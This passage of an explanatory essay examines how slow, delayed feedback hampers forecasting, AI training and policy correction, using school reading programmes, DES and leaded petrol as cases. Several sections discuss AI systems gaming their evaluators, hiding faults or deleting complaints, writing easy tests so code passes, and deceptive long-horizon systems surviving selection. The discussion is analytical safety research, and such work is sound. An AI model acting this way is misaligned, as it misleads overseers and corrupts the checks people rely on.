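AI can also write thousands of precise forecasting questions, which allows more trials in parallel, but the answers won't arrive any sooner. Researchers can check today whether a model's long-range forecasts are consistent, for example whether it gives an event at least as high a chance by 2045 as by 2035. In Tetlock's data, nuclear experts were both better at this kind of reasoning and more accurate than non-experts, so consistency may be a useful sign, although a model could pass every such test and still be wrong about 2045.

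One way to get results sooner is to train and test models on past events whose outcomes are already known. This works best if the model's earlier training data didn't include reports of those outcomes, which is hard to ensure for famous cases. A model that correctly "predicts" the adult earnings of the children in Project STAR may be reproducing published results from that data.

### Simulated people

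Researchers can have a language model play the participants in an experiment instead of asking it for a forecast. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects and more than 100,000 participants. GPT-4 simulated the answers of many different Americans, with and without the experimental message. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in the training data, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

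This matters to anyone choosing among many messages, because the model could rank them before anyone had read one. However, it tended to exaggerate the size of the effects. The participants had also typically answered questions right after reading something, so the effects were measured within minutes.

Later simulations are more detailed. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their answers to a large social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, which predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological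 models did. Both models were tested against real people, but only over hours or weeks.

Simulated people can also be too much alike. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's answers came close to the average opinions in an American election survey but varied less than real respondents' answers. The same prompt also gave different results three months apart. A district that tested its programme on simulated pupils might miss harm to a small group of children.

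### Simulators with a record

Weather models are an example of well-checked simulators. Weather services can compare a ten-day forecast with the actual weather ten days later, and they make new forecasts every day for thousands of places. When a forecaster changes the model, a few months are enough to see whether it has improved. People trust tomorrow's forecast because a very large number of past forecasts have been checked against the actual weather.

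A simulator can sometimes be right about decades for which it has no completed cases. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened. Ten were consistent with the observations, and 14 were after the researchers allowed for the difference between actual and assumed emissions. The early modellers had little record to go on, but they could rely on physics, which people can test in a laboratory and which doesn't change from decade to decade.

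Nobody has laws of that kind for childhood. A simulation could run thousands of pupils through thirteen years of school in an hour, but small errors in how the simulated pupils respond to a lesson might add up over the years or cancel out, and a two-week test wouldn't show which. To find out, the district would need data on cohorts that have already grown up, so that it could build the simulator from some of them and check its predictions against the rest. That would be a real test for programmes similar to the old ones, but the simulator would still be extrapolating if the district used it for lessons from a chatbot, however well it had predicted past outcomes.

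Tetlock and colleagues suggest using simulations to train forecasters. History happens only once, so nobody can know whether the chance of nuclear war in each year between 1997 and 2022 was 5 per cent or practically nothing. A simulated war or financial market can be run thousands of times, which gives forecasters quick feedback and true probabilities to compare with their estimates. However, the simulation may not behave like the real world.

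Even an imperfect forecast can make success more likely in the few real rounds. If forecasts or simulations ruled out enough bad designs to raise the chance of success per try from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one success in four independent tries would rise from 34 to 59 per cent. The district would still have to wait thirteen years to learn which programme had worked.

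## How can an AI system be trained for results that take years?

A forecast can help a district choose among existing reading programmes, but the district might prefer an AI system that designs better ones. Developers usually train a system by having it attempt a task thousands of times and adjusting it after each batch of results. If the result that matters is how the children do as adults, developers have to wait twenty years for the first batch.

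Language models go through two main kinds of training. In pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of existing text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct tokens more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks and receives a reward for each success, and the algorithm makes the successful behaviour more likely. Unlike pre-training, reinforcement learning has to wait for the results of these attempts.

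### One bit per result

A pass-or-fail result answers a single yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries the full bit only if success and failure were equally likely beforehand. If the chance of success was p, the average information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A single success-or-failure result gives, on average, 0.47 bits of information when the chance of success is 10 per cent and 0.08 bits when it is 1 per cent, because people learn little from a failure they expected.

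*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates how much a model can learn from each token it produces in training. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

| Kind of training | Tokens per result | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, at the start | 1 | 16 bits |
| Pre-training, for most of its length | 1 | about 3 bits |
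| RL on long reasoning problems | over 10,000 | under 0.0001 bits |
| RL on tasks that take a person an hour or two | about 1,000,000 | about 0.000001 bits |

The million tokens in the last row is a guess, since AI companies rarely publish such figures.

When an outcome takes ten years, the number of tokens hardly matters, because adding computers speeds up token processing but not a child's growth. Ord cites Steve Newman's point that a model would learn very slowly from month-long projects because it would get only one bit a month. A ten-year plan would provide one bit in 120 months. If ten thousand districts each tried a plan at the same time, they would produce up to 10,000 bits after ten years. At 3 bits per token, pre-training supplies that much in about 3,300 tokens, roughly the length of a magazine article.

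As Ord points out, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and they don't measure how much it needs to learn. Some bits are also more valuable than others. Whether a reading programme worked matters more to a district than the exact wording of a hasty web comment, which a model also has to predict in pre-training. Developers can get more than one bit from a result by giving partial credit, though Ord isn't sure a model could use more than a few.

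*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, tries to explain why reinforcement learning works so well when it gives a model so few bits of information. This training often takes a model from barely managing a task to near perfection in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes brings large gains in ten. The essay proposes that a few well-targeted bits are enough when the model already has nearly all the knowledge it needs, though not enough to teach it a language from scratch.

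This is good news about the amount of data, but it doesn't help much with the number of rounds. Even ten rounds would take a century if each had to wait ten years for its results. The essay also reports that reinforcement learning on language models is very sensitive to stale data, meaning attempts by an earlier version of the model. When a ten-year result arrives, the version that made the plan is ten years old. So developers would have to do most of the training on tasks with faster results, and hope that what the model learns carries over to slower ones.

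### Will practice on quick tasks carry over?

Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano debated this hope roughly two years after Christiano published his story about measurable goals. Ngo expected developers to train systems to reason well on tasks with quick feedback, then use them on tasks with slow feedback. A system with a detailed understanding of the world can work out what a plan will do without trying it first, so Ngo saw little reason for such a system to favor goals that are easy to measure, as Christiano's story requires.

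Christiano agreed that the system might understand what it was doing, but said the developers wouldn't. They rely on trial and error, trying many systems and keeping those that score well. He also asked why the system's skill would carry over to long tasks if its pursuit of high scores would not. A model that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes might well do so over 1,000. Similarly, a model that has learned to earn high rewards in many simulated worlds might try to earn them in the real one. He regarded both as open empirical questions.

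For most goals, a longer horizon means a different task. Someone can add to your knowledge in ten minutes by telling you things, but doing so over a year might require original scientific research. Reducing reported crime over 100 minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over ten years. A model trained only on the short version would have no clear way to extend the goal to the longer one. Ngo thought prediction might be an exception.

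Christiano replied that the short versions are often useless for the same reason. Outside fields like day trading, nobody benefits much from a system that maximises wealth over 100 minutes. Useful work involves preparing for the future, so developers will look for any method that produces good behaviour over longer periods. He thought that once a system's horizon is long enough to be useful, even longer horizons would be much more similar to it. He put the chance that real long-run consequences would be too impractical to use in training at close to 50%.

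### Following instructions or earning high ratings

Ngo thought a general habit of following instructions would carry over even if goals for particular tasks didn't. Developers can't train a model on thousands of ten-year campaigns against crime, but they can give it a huge variety of instructions, enough to make the concept of following them fairly clear. A system that follows instructions has no particular bias toward measurable goals, so if the district asks it to make children literate, it tries to do that rather than something easier to measure.

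Christiano answered that the model could just as naturally learn "do what the person giving the instruction would rate highly" from the same training. In a one-week trial, an AI tutor with either motive would probably teach the same lessons. The two motives might lead to different teaching only years later, when the tutor could please the district either by making children better readers or by preparing them for the district's tests. Ngo's point that long tasks differ from short ones doesn't help decide between the motives, because a tutor with either one would be equally far from its training.

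Whenever a system that seeks high ratings behaves differently in training from one that tries to do what people intend, the system that seeks ratings gets the higher ratings. Ngo accepted this, but pointed out that a model is bad at fooling people for most of its training. It is also given the instructions but usually not the reward, so it may more easily form goals around the concept of human intentions. Similarly, people evolved without any concept of evolutionary fitness. Christiano thought models were already responding to quirks in how people rated them and forming simple pictures of the rating process.

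Ngo and Christiano ended closer to agreement than they began. Both thought the main question was how learned behaviour extends to new situations, and Ngo complained that much of the argument rested on a notion of "natural" generalisation that nobody had examined properly. Christiano said he often argued against people more pessimistic than himself. He put the chance of getting some good form of generalisation, if people really tried, at no less than 25 to 50 per cent and no more than 50 to 75 per cent.

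### Training feedback and deployment feedback

Ngo also distinguished training feedback, which adjusts a system's parameters, from deployment feedback, which developers use to decide whether to release, keep or withdraw a system. Training feedback has to be cheap because developers need it many times over. They need deployment feedback far less often, so they can wait for it and spend more on it. Another participant in the exchange suggested that a piece of deployment feedback could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a piece of training feedback.

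Ngo saw this gap as a safeguard. A system that has never trained on deployment feedback has had no chance to learn to game it, and thousands of researchers might spend years studying what the most powerful systems do. Developers could still unintentionally select for systems that fool those researchers, but each round of selection would take years. Ngo called such slow trial and error a very weak force compared with deliberate design and with trial and error over days or weeks. If he is right, the shortage of rounds that limits how well developers can learn what works over twenty years also limits how far they can accidentally select for systems that only seem to work.

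Christiano expected the gap to be much smaller, because developers will try various training methods and keep those that score well on deployment feedback, which is by definition their best estimate of what they care about. He thought they could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. They could also train a model to predict deployment feedback and use its predictions as training feedback. If a system already knew everything it needed about the world, changing its motives might take only a small amount of data.

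He also counted horizons in powers of ten. Going from one second to one month multiplies the horizon about 2.6 million times, while going from one month to two years multiplies it only 24 times. A training method that can handle the first increase might well handle the second. Going from two years to twenty is a smaller increase still, only tenfold, but checking that the system has managed it takes twenty years.

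Christiano illustrated his worry with an example he considered much better than the real situation. Developers train a system on people's evaluations after one week, decide whether to deploy it based on evaluations after one year, and really care about evaluations after a hundred years. He still saw a significant chance of getting systems that do well over a year but not indefinitely, especially if developers also select for good results over two years. Ngo found it hard to reason about a system being aligned indefinitely, so he preferred to ask whether a system trained on one-week evaluations that also did well over a year would later fail badly enough to cause a disaster. He doubted that it would.

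### What recent evidence can settle

Some of this can be tested, including whether AI systems can manage longer tasks. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, that was about an hour and a half. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

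AI systems' skill at long tasks has grown quickly, but this is weak evidence that skill carries over from short tasks, because companies also train models on increasingly long tasks. A long task can also have a short feedback delay. When a model finishes a program that would have taken a person two days, a computer can test it within minutes, but no similar test exists for a plan for a child's education.

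Other evidence suggests that what systems learn through reinforcement learning transfers rather poorly to other tasks. Ord recalls that training a DeepMind system on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another, and that DeepMind's superhuman Go player couldn't have beaten a child at tic-tac-toe. He expects further reinforcement learning to improve the skills that developers choose to train, but to bring less general improvement than pre-training did. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* similarly describes sudden gains on the rewarded task, with little effect or slight losses on others. If so, training a system to write code may not improve its judgement about schools much, and the system would have to rely mostly on what people have written about them.

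The same essay gives some support to Christiano's idea that a small amount of data can change a capable model. But the successes it describes are on tasks that developers can check, so they don't show that a few slow results would be enough to give a system good motives.

The disagreement about motives is harder to settle by testing, because systems that please their raters and systems that follow instructions can look the same for years. Christiano thought this was worse than a lack of training data, because people couldn't even compare training methods by watching which systems behaved well over long periods.

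### Learning from past decisions

Developers who can't wait for new results can train a model on old ones. Christiano's 10,000 one-year plans are an example, and a school district could similarly collect decisions from the 1990s along with what later happened to the pupils. Developers can reuse these records in training as often as they like.

The records leave out many of the causes, though. Suppose a reading programme has no effect, but energetic head teachers are more likely to adopt it. In schools with energetic heads, 85 per cent of children finish school, and in the others 75 per cent do. If energetic heads run 80 per cent of the schools that adopted the programme and 20 per cent of those that didn't, the completion rate will be 83 per cent in schools with the programme and 77 per cent in schools without it. A model trained on these records will recommend a useless programme because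 it seems to add six percentage points. More records of the same kind would make that difference look more certain. The district could avoid this by using records of programmes it had assigned by lottery, but few such records exist.

The answers may also be in the model's pre-training data, as with forecasts of past events. Suppose the model has memorised the answers to half of the cases and gets 60 per cent of the rest right. It will score 80 per cent on the historical test and 60 per cent on new decisions. Training would also reinforce recall, which is useless for a plan that nobody has tried. Developers could pre-train a model only on text from before the decisions, but they would have less text to use and could easily include later documents that have the wrong date.

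Even complete records describe only what people did. A model can be trained on a decision from 1998 many times, but it can't test a different one. If it proposes a new kind of programme, the developers have no past result to use in rewarding or correcting it.

### Practising on forecasts

Developers can also train a model on forecasting questions that have recently resolved. This replaces a few questions about the next twenty years with thousands about the next few weeks. Because the answers are new, a model with older pre-training data can't have read them. As noted earlier, this kind of training has made a small model competitive on short-range questions.

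Prediction is also the skill that Ngo thought most likely to carry over. Christiano expected a model trained to predict one day ahead to do badly at first over 10 or 100 days, then to improve greatly with a moderate amount of practice at the longer range. That seems plausible. Developers can collect examples for 100-day predictions within a year, but for twenty-year predictions they would have to use historical records, with the problems just described.

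A system that designs reading programmes would also search thousands of them for the one with the highest forecast. As with an early indicator, it would tend to pick programmes that the forecaster overrates, and the district would find this out only when the children grew up.

### Predicting a later verdict

Developers already use learned evaluators, mostly to predict immediate reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model, the evaluator, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to score well with the evaluator, which can supply millions of judgements after learning from a much smaller number made by people.

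The people making the comparisons usually see only the answers, and can't know how anyone who follows the advice will be doing a year later. Denton and colleagues call the resulting focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". They list benefits that users notice at once alongside harms that may build up over time. For example, help with a difficult task saves effort, but regular help may stop someone from learning the skill. A companion that always agrees is comforting, but may make ordinary relationships seem like hard work. The paper also cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made them more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise.

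Denton and colleagues review existing research and don't test a new training method. The evidence is also mixed. Companion systems seem to benefit some people who already have a moderate social network, and practising a hard conversation with an AI can make someone more confident in the real one. Denton and colleagues also accept that the models' behaviour is only one of many causes.

One remedy would be to train the evaluator on later judgments, such as whether users are glad after a year that they took the advice. Denton and colleagues want developers to find ways to turn long-term studies into training objectives, but they admit that the results generally come too late and rarely influence how developers build models. The studies are also hard to run on a large scale, and researchers struggle to trace a change in someone's life to a particular model behaviour. It is also unclear who should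 decide what counts as a good result, since a system that overrides people's preferences for the sake of their long-term welfare may be paternalistic.

Temporal-difference learning can shorten the wait for feedback. Christiano mentioned a version in which a model learns to predict what its own judgement will be one minute later. A district could do this in yearly steps. An evaluator would use a six-year-old's record to predict its own assessment of that child at seven, and so on up to eighteen, when the district knows who finished school. Because the district has children of every age, it could observe all twelve steps in a single year. Demographers do something similar when they estimate a newborn's life expectancy from one year's death rates at every age.

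This method avoids a twelve-year wait, but each step passes on only the effects that the records capture. If the records miss 5 per cent of a programme's lasting effect at each yearly step, the evaluator will credit the programme with only 54 per cent of that effect after twelve steps. Like the surrogate index, the method also assumes that today's younger children will develop as the older ones did.

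Systems can also learn to exploit the evaluator. When OpenAI trained its instruction-following model InstructGPT against a model that predicted human ratings, real ratings at first rose with the predicted ones. With too much training, real ratings fell while predicted ratings kept rising. The developers could notice this because they could get new human ratings straight away. If the evaluator had been predicting a verdict that was ten years away, they could have kept training in the wrong direction for a long time.

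### Rewarding sound steps

The methods described so far all try to reward a system for results or predicted results. Process-based training rewards it for steps that a judge finds sound, so nobody has to wait for the results. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for it in a 2022 post for the research organisation Ought, using the example of an AI adviser that helps run a business.

| Kind of training | How the adviser learns |
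|---|---|
| Outcome-based | From the business returns, or other long-term results, of its decisions about trades, product launches and hiring |
| Process-based | By imitating actions that a human supervisor, with AI tools to examine them thoroughly, judges to be good in advance |
| In between | By imitating actions that people chose in advance, with a predictor of long-term results to pick among those that look equally good |

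Ought argued that process-based training would be especially useful where outcomes aren't available, as in long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research. In the longer run, it would also make systems less likely to game a measure of success. The in-between version seems a sensible compromise for a district. If a predictor may choose only among four programmes that experienced teachers already consider sound, it has little opportunity to pick a bizarre one that it overrates.

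Mathematics provides some evidence that judging steps can work. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that an evaluator trained on the individual steps of solutions was much more reliable than one trained on final answers. OpenAI didn't know how far this would extend beyond mathematics, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later had trouble making step-by-step rewards work when it trained its R1 reasoning model. Researchers can compare the two methods in mathematics by checking the answers, but for reading programmes they would have to wait until the children had grown up.

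Process-based training uses a judge's understanding in place of the missing feedback from outcomes, so the system learns the judge's mistakes too. Before CAST, a panel of good cardiologists might have approved every step of a plan to suppress extra heartbeats. A sensible judge watching someone prepare cassava might have told her to skip the steps that seemed to do nothing. Process-based training can make a system apply existing knowledge more carefully, but it can't reveal errors in that knowledge.

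It also requires a judge who can follow the system's reasoning. In a discussion with the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, Christiano doubted that a layperson could settle an argument between two senior engineers at Amazon. Barak's side suggested asking for claims that people could check without understanding the code, such as a promise to reduce a website's response time by a certain amount. This works well for websites, but if a system promised better-educated adults in 2046, the district couldn't check that claim in time either.

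Christiano also expected commercial pressure to favour judging AI by outcomes. A company can read an AI's code and ask it to explain its choices, or it can run the code and see what users say in the first hour. Running the code is extremely useful, and becomes more useful as the AI surpasses the people reading its work. But if the company rewards good results in the first hour, it also rewards code that hides faults or deletes complaints. When it discovers the deception months later, it may be tempted to train the AI on those cases as examples of what not to do.

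The system might then learn not to deceive, or it might learn to deceive only in ways that nobody will catch later. Christiano described a group in which 95 per cent of systems have short-term goals and 5 per cent have long-term ones. If the 95 per cent cheat whenever they can and the company removes those it catches, it keeps the 5 per cent with long-term goals. Late feedback could therefore produce systems that plan further ahead than anyone intended. He put the chance of a serious problem of this kind at about 40 per cent if developers kept using roughly the same techniques, and called that a wild guess. One objection was that companies would notice the damage to their own profits and deal with the cause. That is more likely if the damage appears within a few quarters than after twenty years.

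An update to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* identifies a more recent version of process-based training as MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The system learns to choose each step only for the approval that step receives, while the overseer considers long-term effects when giving approval. Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If its reward depends on the whole job, it may write easy tests so that its program will pass. If it receives a separate reward for the tests, and nothing that happens later can change that reward, it has no reason to make them easy.

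In a reading programme, the overseer would approve or reject each lesson plan based on its likely effect on the children as adults. The AI would have less reason to scheme for a good result thirteen years away, but it would learn only what the overseer had already guessed about that result. The overseer would have only a few generations of schoolchildren who have already grown up to learn from.

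## Can mistakes be corrected when the harm shows late?

An overseer who approves lesson plans one at a time could still learn, thirteen years later, that the plans had harmed the children. By then other districts may have copied the plans. The damage depends on how many people the plans have reached and how quickly districts can stop using them.

### How far a practice spreads before the first result

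Exposure is the number of people or organisations a practice has affected before anyone knows its outcome. If use grows at a steady rate,

exposure = initial users × (yearly growth factor)^(delay in years)

The table shows how many times larger the group of users has become when the first result arrives.

| Yearly growth in use | 3-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 9.3 |
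| 50% | 3.4 | 58 |
| 100% | 8 | 1,024 |

Suppose a thousand pupils start using a chatbot tutor, the number doubles every year, and any harm takes ten years to appear. By the time the first thousand show signs of harm, 1,024,000 pupils will have used it. Even if every school stops that day, more than a million of them will wait up to ten years to find out whether it harmed them too. If officials argue about the evidence for three years before acting, the total grows eightfold, to about 8.2 million.

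Growth stops earlier if there are no pupils left to reach. In a country with only 100,000 pupils, the tutor would reach all of them before the end of the seventh year, so its use would grow a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold. But then researchers would have no comparison group.

A comparison group can shorten the argument that follows the first result, though it doesn't make that result arrive sooner. Suppose the tutor raises the share of pupils with some problem from 10 to 12 per cent. With 5,000 pupils in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 700 times. If use were doubling every year, ending the argument five years sooner would prevent a 32-fold increase in exposure.

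### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that the English chemist Charles Dodds first made in 1938. American doctors began to use it in 1941 and soon gave it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter…* (Fillion and Torny, 2021) recounts that two Harvard physicians, George and Olive Smith, had proposed that pregnancies fail when the mother has too little oestrogen.

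Studies in the late 1930s showed that DES could cause tumours in mice, and Dodds himself suspected it might cause cancer in women. The American regulator approved the drug anyway, according to *Are the Effects of DES Over?* (Zamora-León, 2021). The Smiths then reported fewer miscarriages among women who took it, but they hadn't chosen their comparison group at random, and the study wasn't blind (*Maternal exposure to diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy and increased breast cancer risk*).

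In 1953, a randomised trial at the University of Chicago found that DES didn't prevent complications of pregnancy. Doctors went on prescribing it because the Smiths' theory was so widely accepted. Between 1960 and 1970, they prescribed it to about 25,000 pregnant women a year, or roughly a quarter of a million over the decade, according to *Revisiting Estrogen for the Treatment of Endocrine-Resistant Breast Cancer*.

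The harm appeared in the daughters of women who had taken DES during pregnancy. In April 1970, the physician Arthur Herbst published six cases of a rare cancer, clear cell adenocarcinoma, in women aged 15 to 22. The next year his team linked the cancer to the mothers' use of DES, and in November 1971 the regulator told doctors not to give DES to pregnant women. The discovery involved some luck, since the patients happened to come to the same hospital. The cancer was also so unusual at that age that a few cases stood out. Later studies found more breast cancer in the daughters after age 40, but breast cancer is common enough that a doctor would hardly have noticed a few extra cases.

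Because a pregnancy lasts nine months, the thirty years from 1941 to 1971 allowed forty rounds of feedback on whether DES prevented miscarriages, but only one on whether it harmed the patients' daughters at age twenty. Doctors didn't need to wait for the slower result, because once they knew the drug didn't work, even a small unknown risk was a reason to stop prescribing it. The worst failure was that they ignored the quick and fairly clear evidence that DES didn't prevent miscarriages.

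France could have acted on the American result without waiting for a case of its own. Albert Netter, a leading gynaecologist, invited Herbst to present his findings there in 1972, but most of the senior doctors who heard him didn't believe their own patients were at risk. Some cited differences in dose or the French practice of combining DES with another hormone. Janine Henry-Suchet, a young obstetrician who had prescribed the drug, wrote to the members of the national society of obstetricians and got three replies. The authorities acted only after the first French case appeared in 1975. They removed the prevention of miscarriage from the drug's approved uses in 1976 and listed pregnancy as a reason not to prescribe it in 1977.

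*Long-term cancer risk in women given diethylstilbestrol (DES) during pregnancy* estimates that two million women in the United States and perhaps four million worldwide were exposed, while Zamora-León puts the number of people exposed at over ten million. Studies of the women's grandchildren have found irregular periods in granddaughters and more malformations of the penis in grandsons, but the findings are preliminary because the grandchildren are only now reaching the ages at which cancers become common.

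### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors wanted a petrol additive that would stop its new high-performance engine from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead worked. The history below comes mostly from *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's chapter in a European Environment Agency report on ignored warnings. Herbert Needleman isn't neutral, since he did some of the research and the lead industry attacked him for it, but the dates and official decisions don't depend on his opinion.

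The warnings about leaded gasoline came before most of the sales. In 1922, the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably settle along busy streets. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". In October 1924, five workers died within days at one plant and 35 others had severe neurological symptoms.

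The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. The physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to the manufacturer, argued that 27 months of public use would already have revealed any danger. That might have been long enough to reveal a poison that kills within weeks, but not necessarily one that acts gradually.

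A committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and asked for the research to continue with public money. The Public Health Service never did that research, and for the next forty years the makers of leaded petrol paid for all the studies of the additive. By the late 1930s, the additive was in at least 70 per cent of American petrol.

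The industry's chief scientist, Robert Kehoe, also had a bad comparison group. He compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant, found lead in both, and concluded that it was natural and fairly harmless. When critics objected, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed why this proved little. He estimated from ancient bodies, deep-sea fish and old layers of Greenland ice that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. According to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, 99.8 per cent of young American children in a survey from 1976 to 1980 had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, above the level at which American authorities would now intervene.

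The government ordered a reduction in December 1973, forty-eight years after the conference. It acted partly for health reasons and partly because car makers were about to install catalytic converters to reduce other pollution, and lead ruins the platinum in them. Convincing evidence that low levels of lead reduce children's IQ did not come until 1979, as *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* notes. Needleman had collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children. The teeth preserved a record of the children's earlier exposure, so he didn't have to wait for a new generation to grow up.

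Forty-eight years was long enough for at least two twenty-year rounds, but the United States used only one, and used it late. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or roughly two and a half each.

Once people acted, they could quickly see exposure falling. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Shanghai phased out leaded petrol in 1997 as a pilot. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share of children with blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre fell from 57.8 to 25.7 per cent in a year, and China banned leaded petrol nationally in 2000. The Shanghai figures have no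 comparison city, but such a large, fast drop is hard to explain any other way. Blood lead was a useful early indicator by then because researchers elsewhere had already connected it with IQ.

### Control comes early or knowledge comes late

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol, which engines and refineries had come to rely on.

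The dilemma fits DES less well. Nobody had built anything around the drug, and a doctor could stop prescribing it immediately. But stopping didn't help the daughters whose mothers had already taken it. A policy can be easy to reverse even when its effects on people are permanent, and people who call a reform "reversible" can overlook this.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and do little harm if they prove wrong. Others had made a similar case for politics. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers make small adjustments, compare the results with what they expected, and avoid changes so complex that they can't tell what caused what. In 1959, the political economist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't list every option and rank every value before they choose, and instead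 "muddle through" by comparing the present policy with a slightly different one. He also thought this method was better, because people can learn from each small step and fix mistakes fairly quickly.

Gradual reform works only if the results of each small step arrive before the next one. A post on Econlib makes this objection to Popper by comparing the Porsche 911, which engineers have refined for decades, with American health care, which also developed through many small repairs and ended up a mess. The engineers get quick, accurate feedback and have a reason to respond to it. The comparison doesn't show that one grand redesign of health care would have gone better, since its designers would have had even less to learn from.

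### What small steps need

*Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks* (Cox, 2019) uses reinforcement learning to examine muddling through, which Lindblom presented as an alternative to finding the best policy. Cox argues that sparse, delayed and incomplete feedback weakens the method even when everyone involved wants the same thing. But he also finds that muddling through can be a way to find the best policy. Many learning algorithms start with no information about how their actions lead to rewards, make small adjustments after each result, and still reach it.

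A simple version of the adjustment is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

where α, the learning rate, is the share of the surprise that the learner acts on. If results contain no noise, each round removes a share α of the remaining error. With α at 0.1, three rounds leave 73 per cent of the error, and it takes 22 rounds to get it down to about 10 per cent. With α at 0.5, three rounds leave only 12.5 per cent, but one unlucky result can then move the estimate halfway to a wrong value.

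The guarantees that Cox cites hold only if the learning rate is small enough, no choice is irreversible and no outcome is fatal. A district with three rounds has trouble meeting these conditions, because small steps won't get it far and large ones may harm children whom it can't teach again.

Cox also describes methods for learning without risking disaster, which engineers have used to teach drones to fly. A learner can keep to a policy it knows is safe where it is very uncertain, and experiment only where it can predict the effects fairly well. It can also keep its changes small enough not to upset the system, which Cox notes works for systems in which small changes have small effects. That isn't always true of schools, where the Indian computer lessons showed that moving the same lessons from after school to school hours can turn a gain into a loss.

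He takes six lessons from systems in which several AI agents learn together:

1. Compare the result of each action with what people expected, and change the policy accordingly.
2. Experiment, preferably at random, because nobody knows the best policy in advance.
3. Change slowly when results are better than expected and quickly when they are worse.
4. Have different people make decisions and evaluate them.
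5. Reward each participant for the difference they made.
6. Learn from the experience of others.

Several of these lessons would have helped in the histories above. The makers of leaded petrol paid for the research on its safety, so they were judging their own product. French doctors knew of another country's results and dismissed them. American doctors got a worse result than they expected in 1953 and hardly changed course. The third lesson is also an argument against replacing a reading programme before anyone has evaluated it, which Cox calls "policy churn".

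None of the six makes a slow result arrive sooner, though. The algorithms that inspired them usually learn in simulations or on tasks with quick results, where they can fail thousands of times. Cox accepts that human organisations are different, and that sharing experience works best among agents with the same goal.

### How many tries before an irreversible loss?

The researcher John Wentworth applied the worry to AI in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). People usually make technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If that works for AI, he argues, humanity probably survives, so people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where it fails.

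Wentworth gives several reasons it might fail. People may hide problems, as programmers would if their boss paid them for fewer error messages. Others may not know what to ask. In his example, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator for the home, and nobody asks whether it would also make a good bomb. The Chicago trial of DES had a milder version of this problem, because it was designed to test whether the drug helped pregnancies, not how the daughters would fare at twenty.

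Slow harm is another reason, and his example is leaded petrol. A test would have had to run for decades on a large scale, and the use of leaded petrol was in effect that test. He is right about the effect on IQ, but he goes too far in suggesting that nobody could see the problem. Henderson described it in 1925, and the committee asked for the kind of long study that would have tested Henderson's prediction. Lead is better evidence that people won't pay for slow feedback than that they can't get it.

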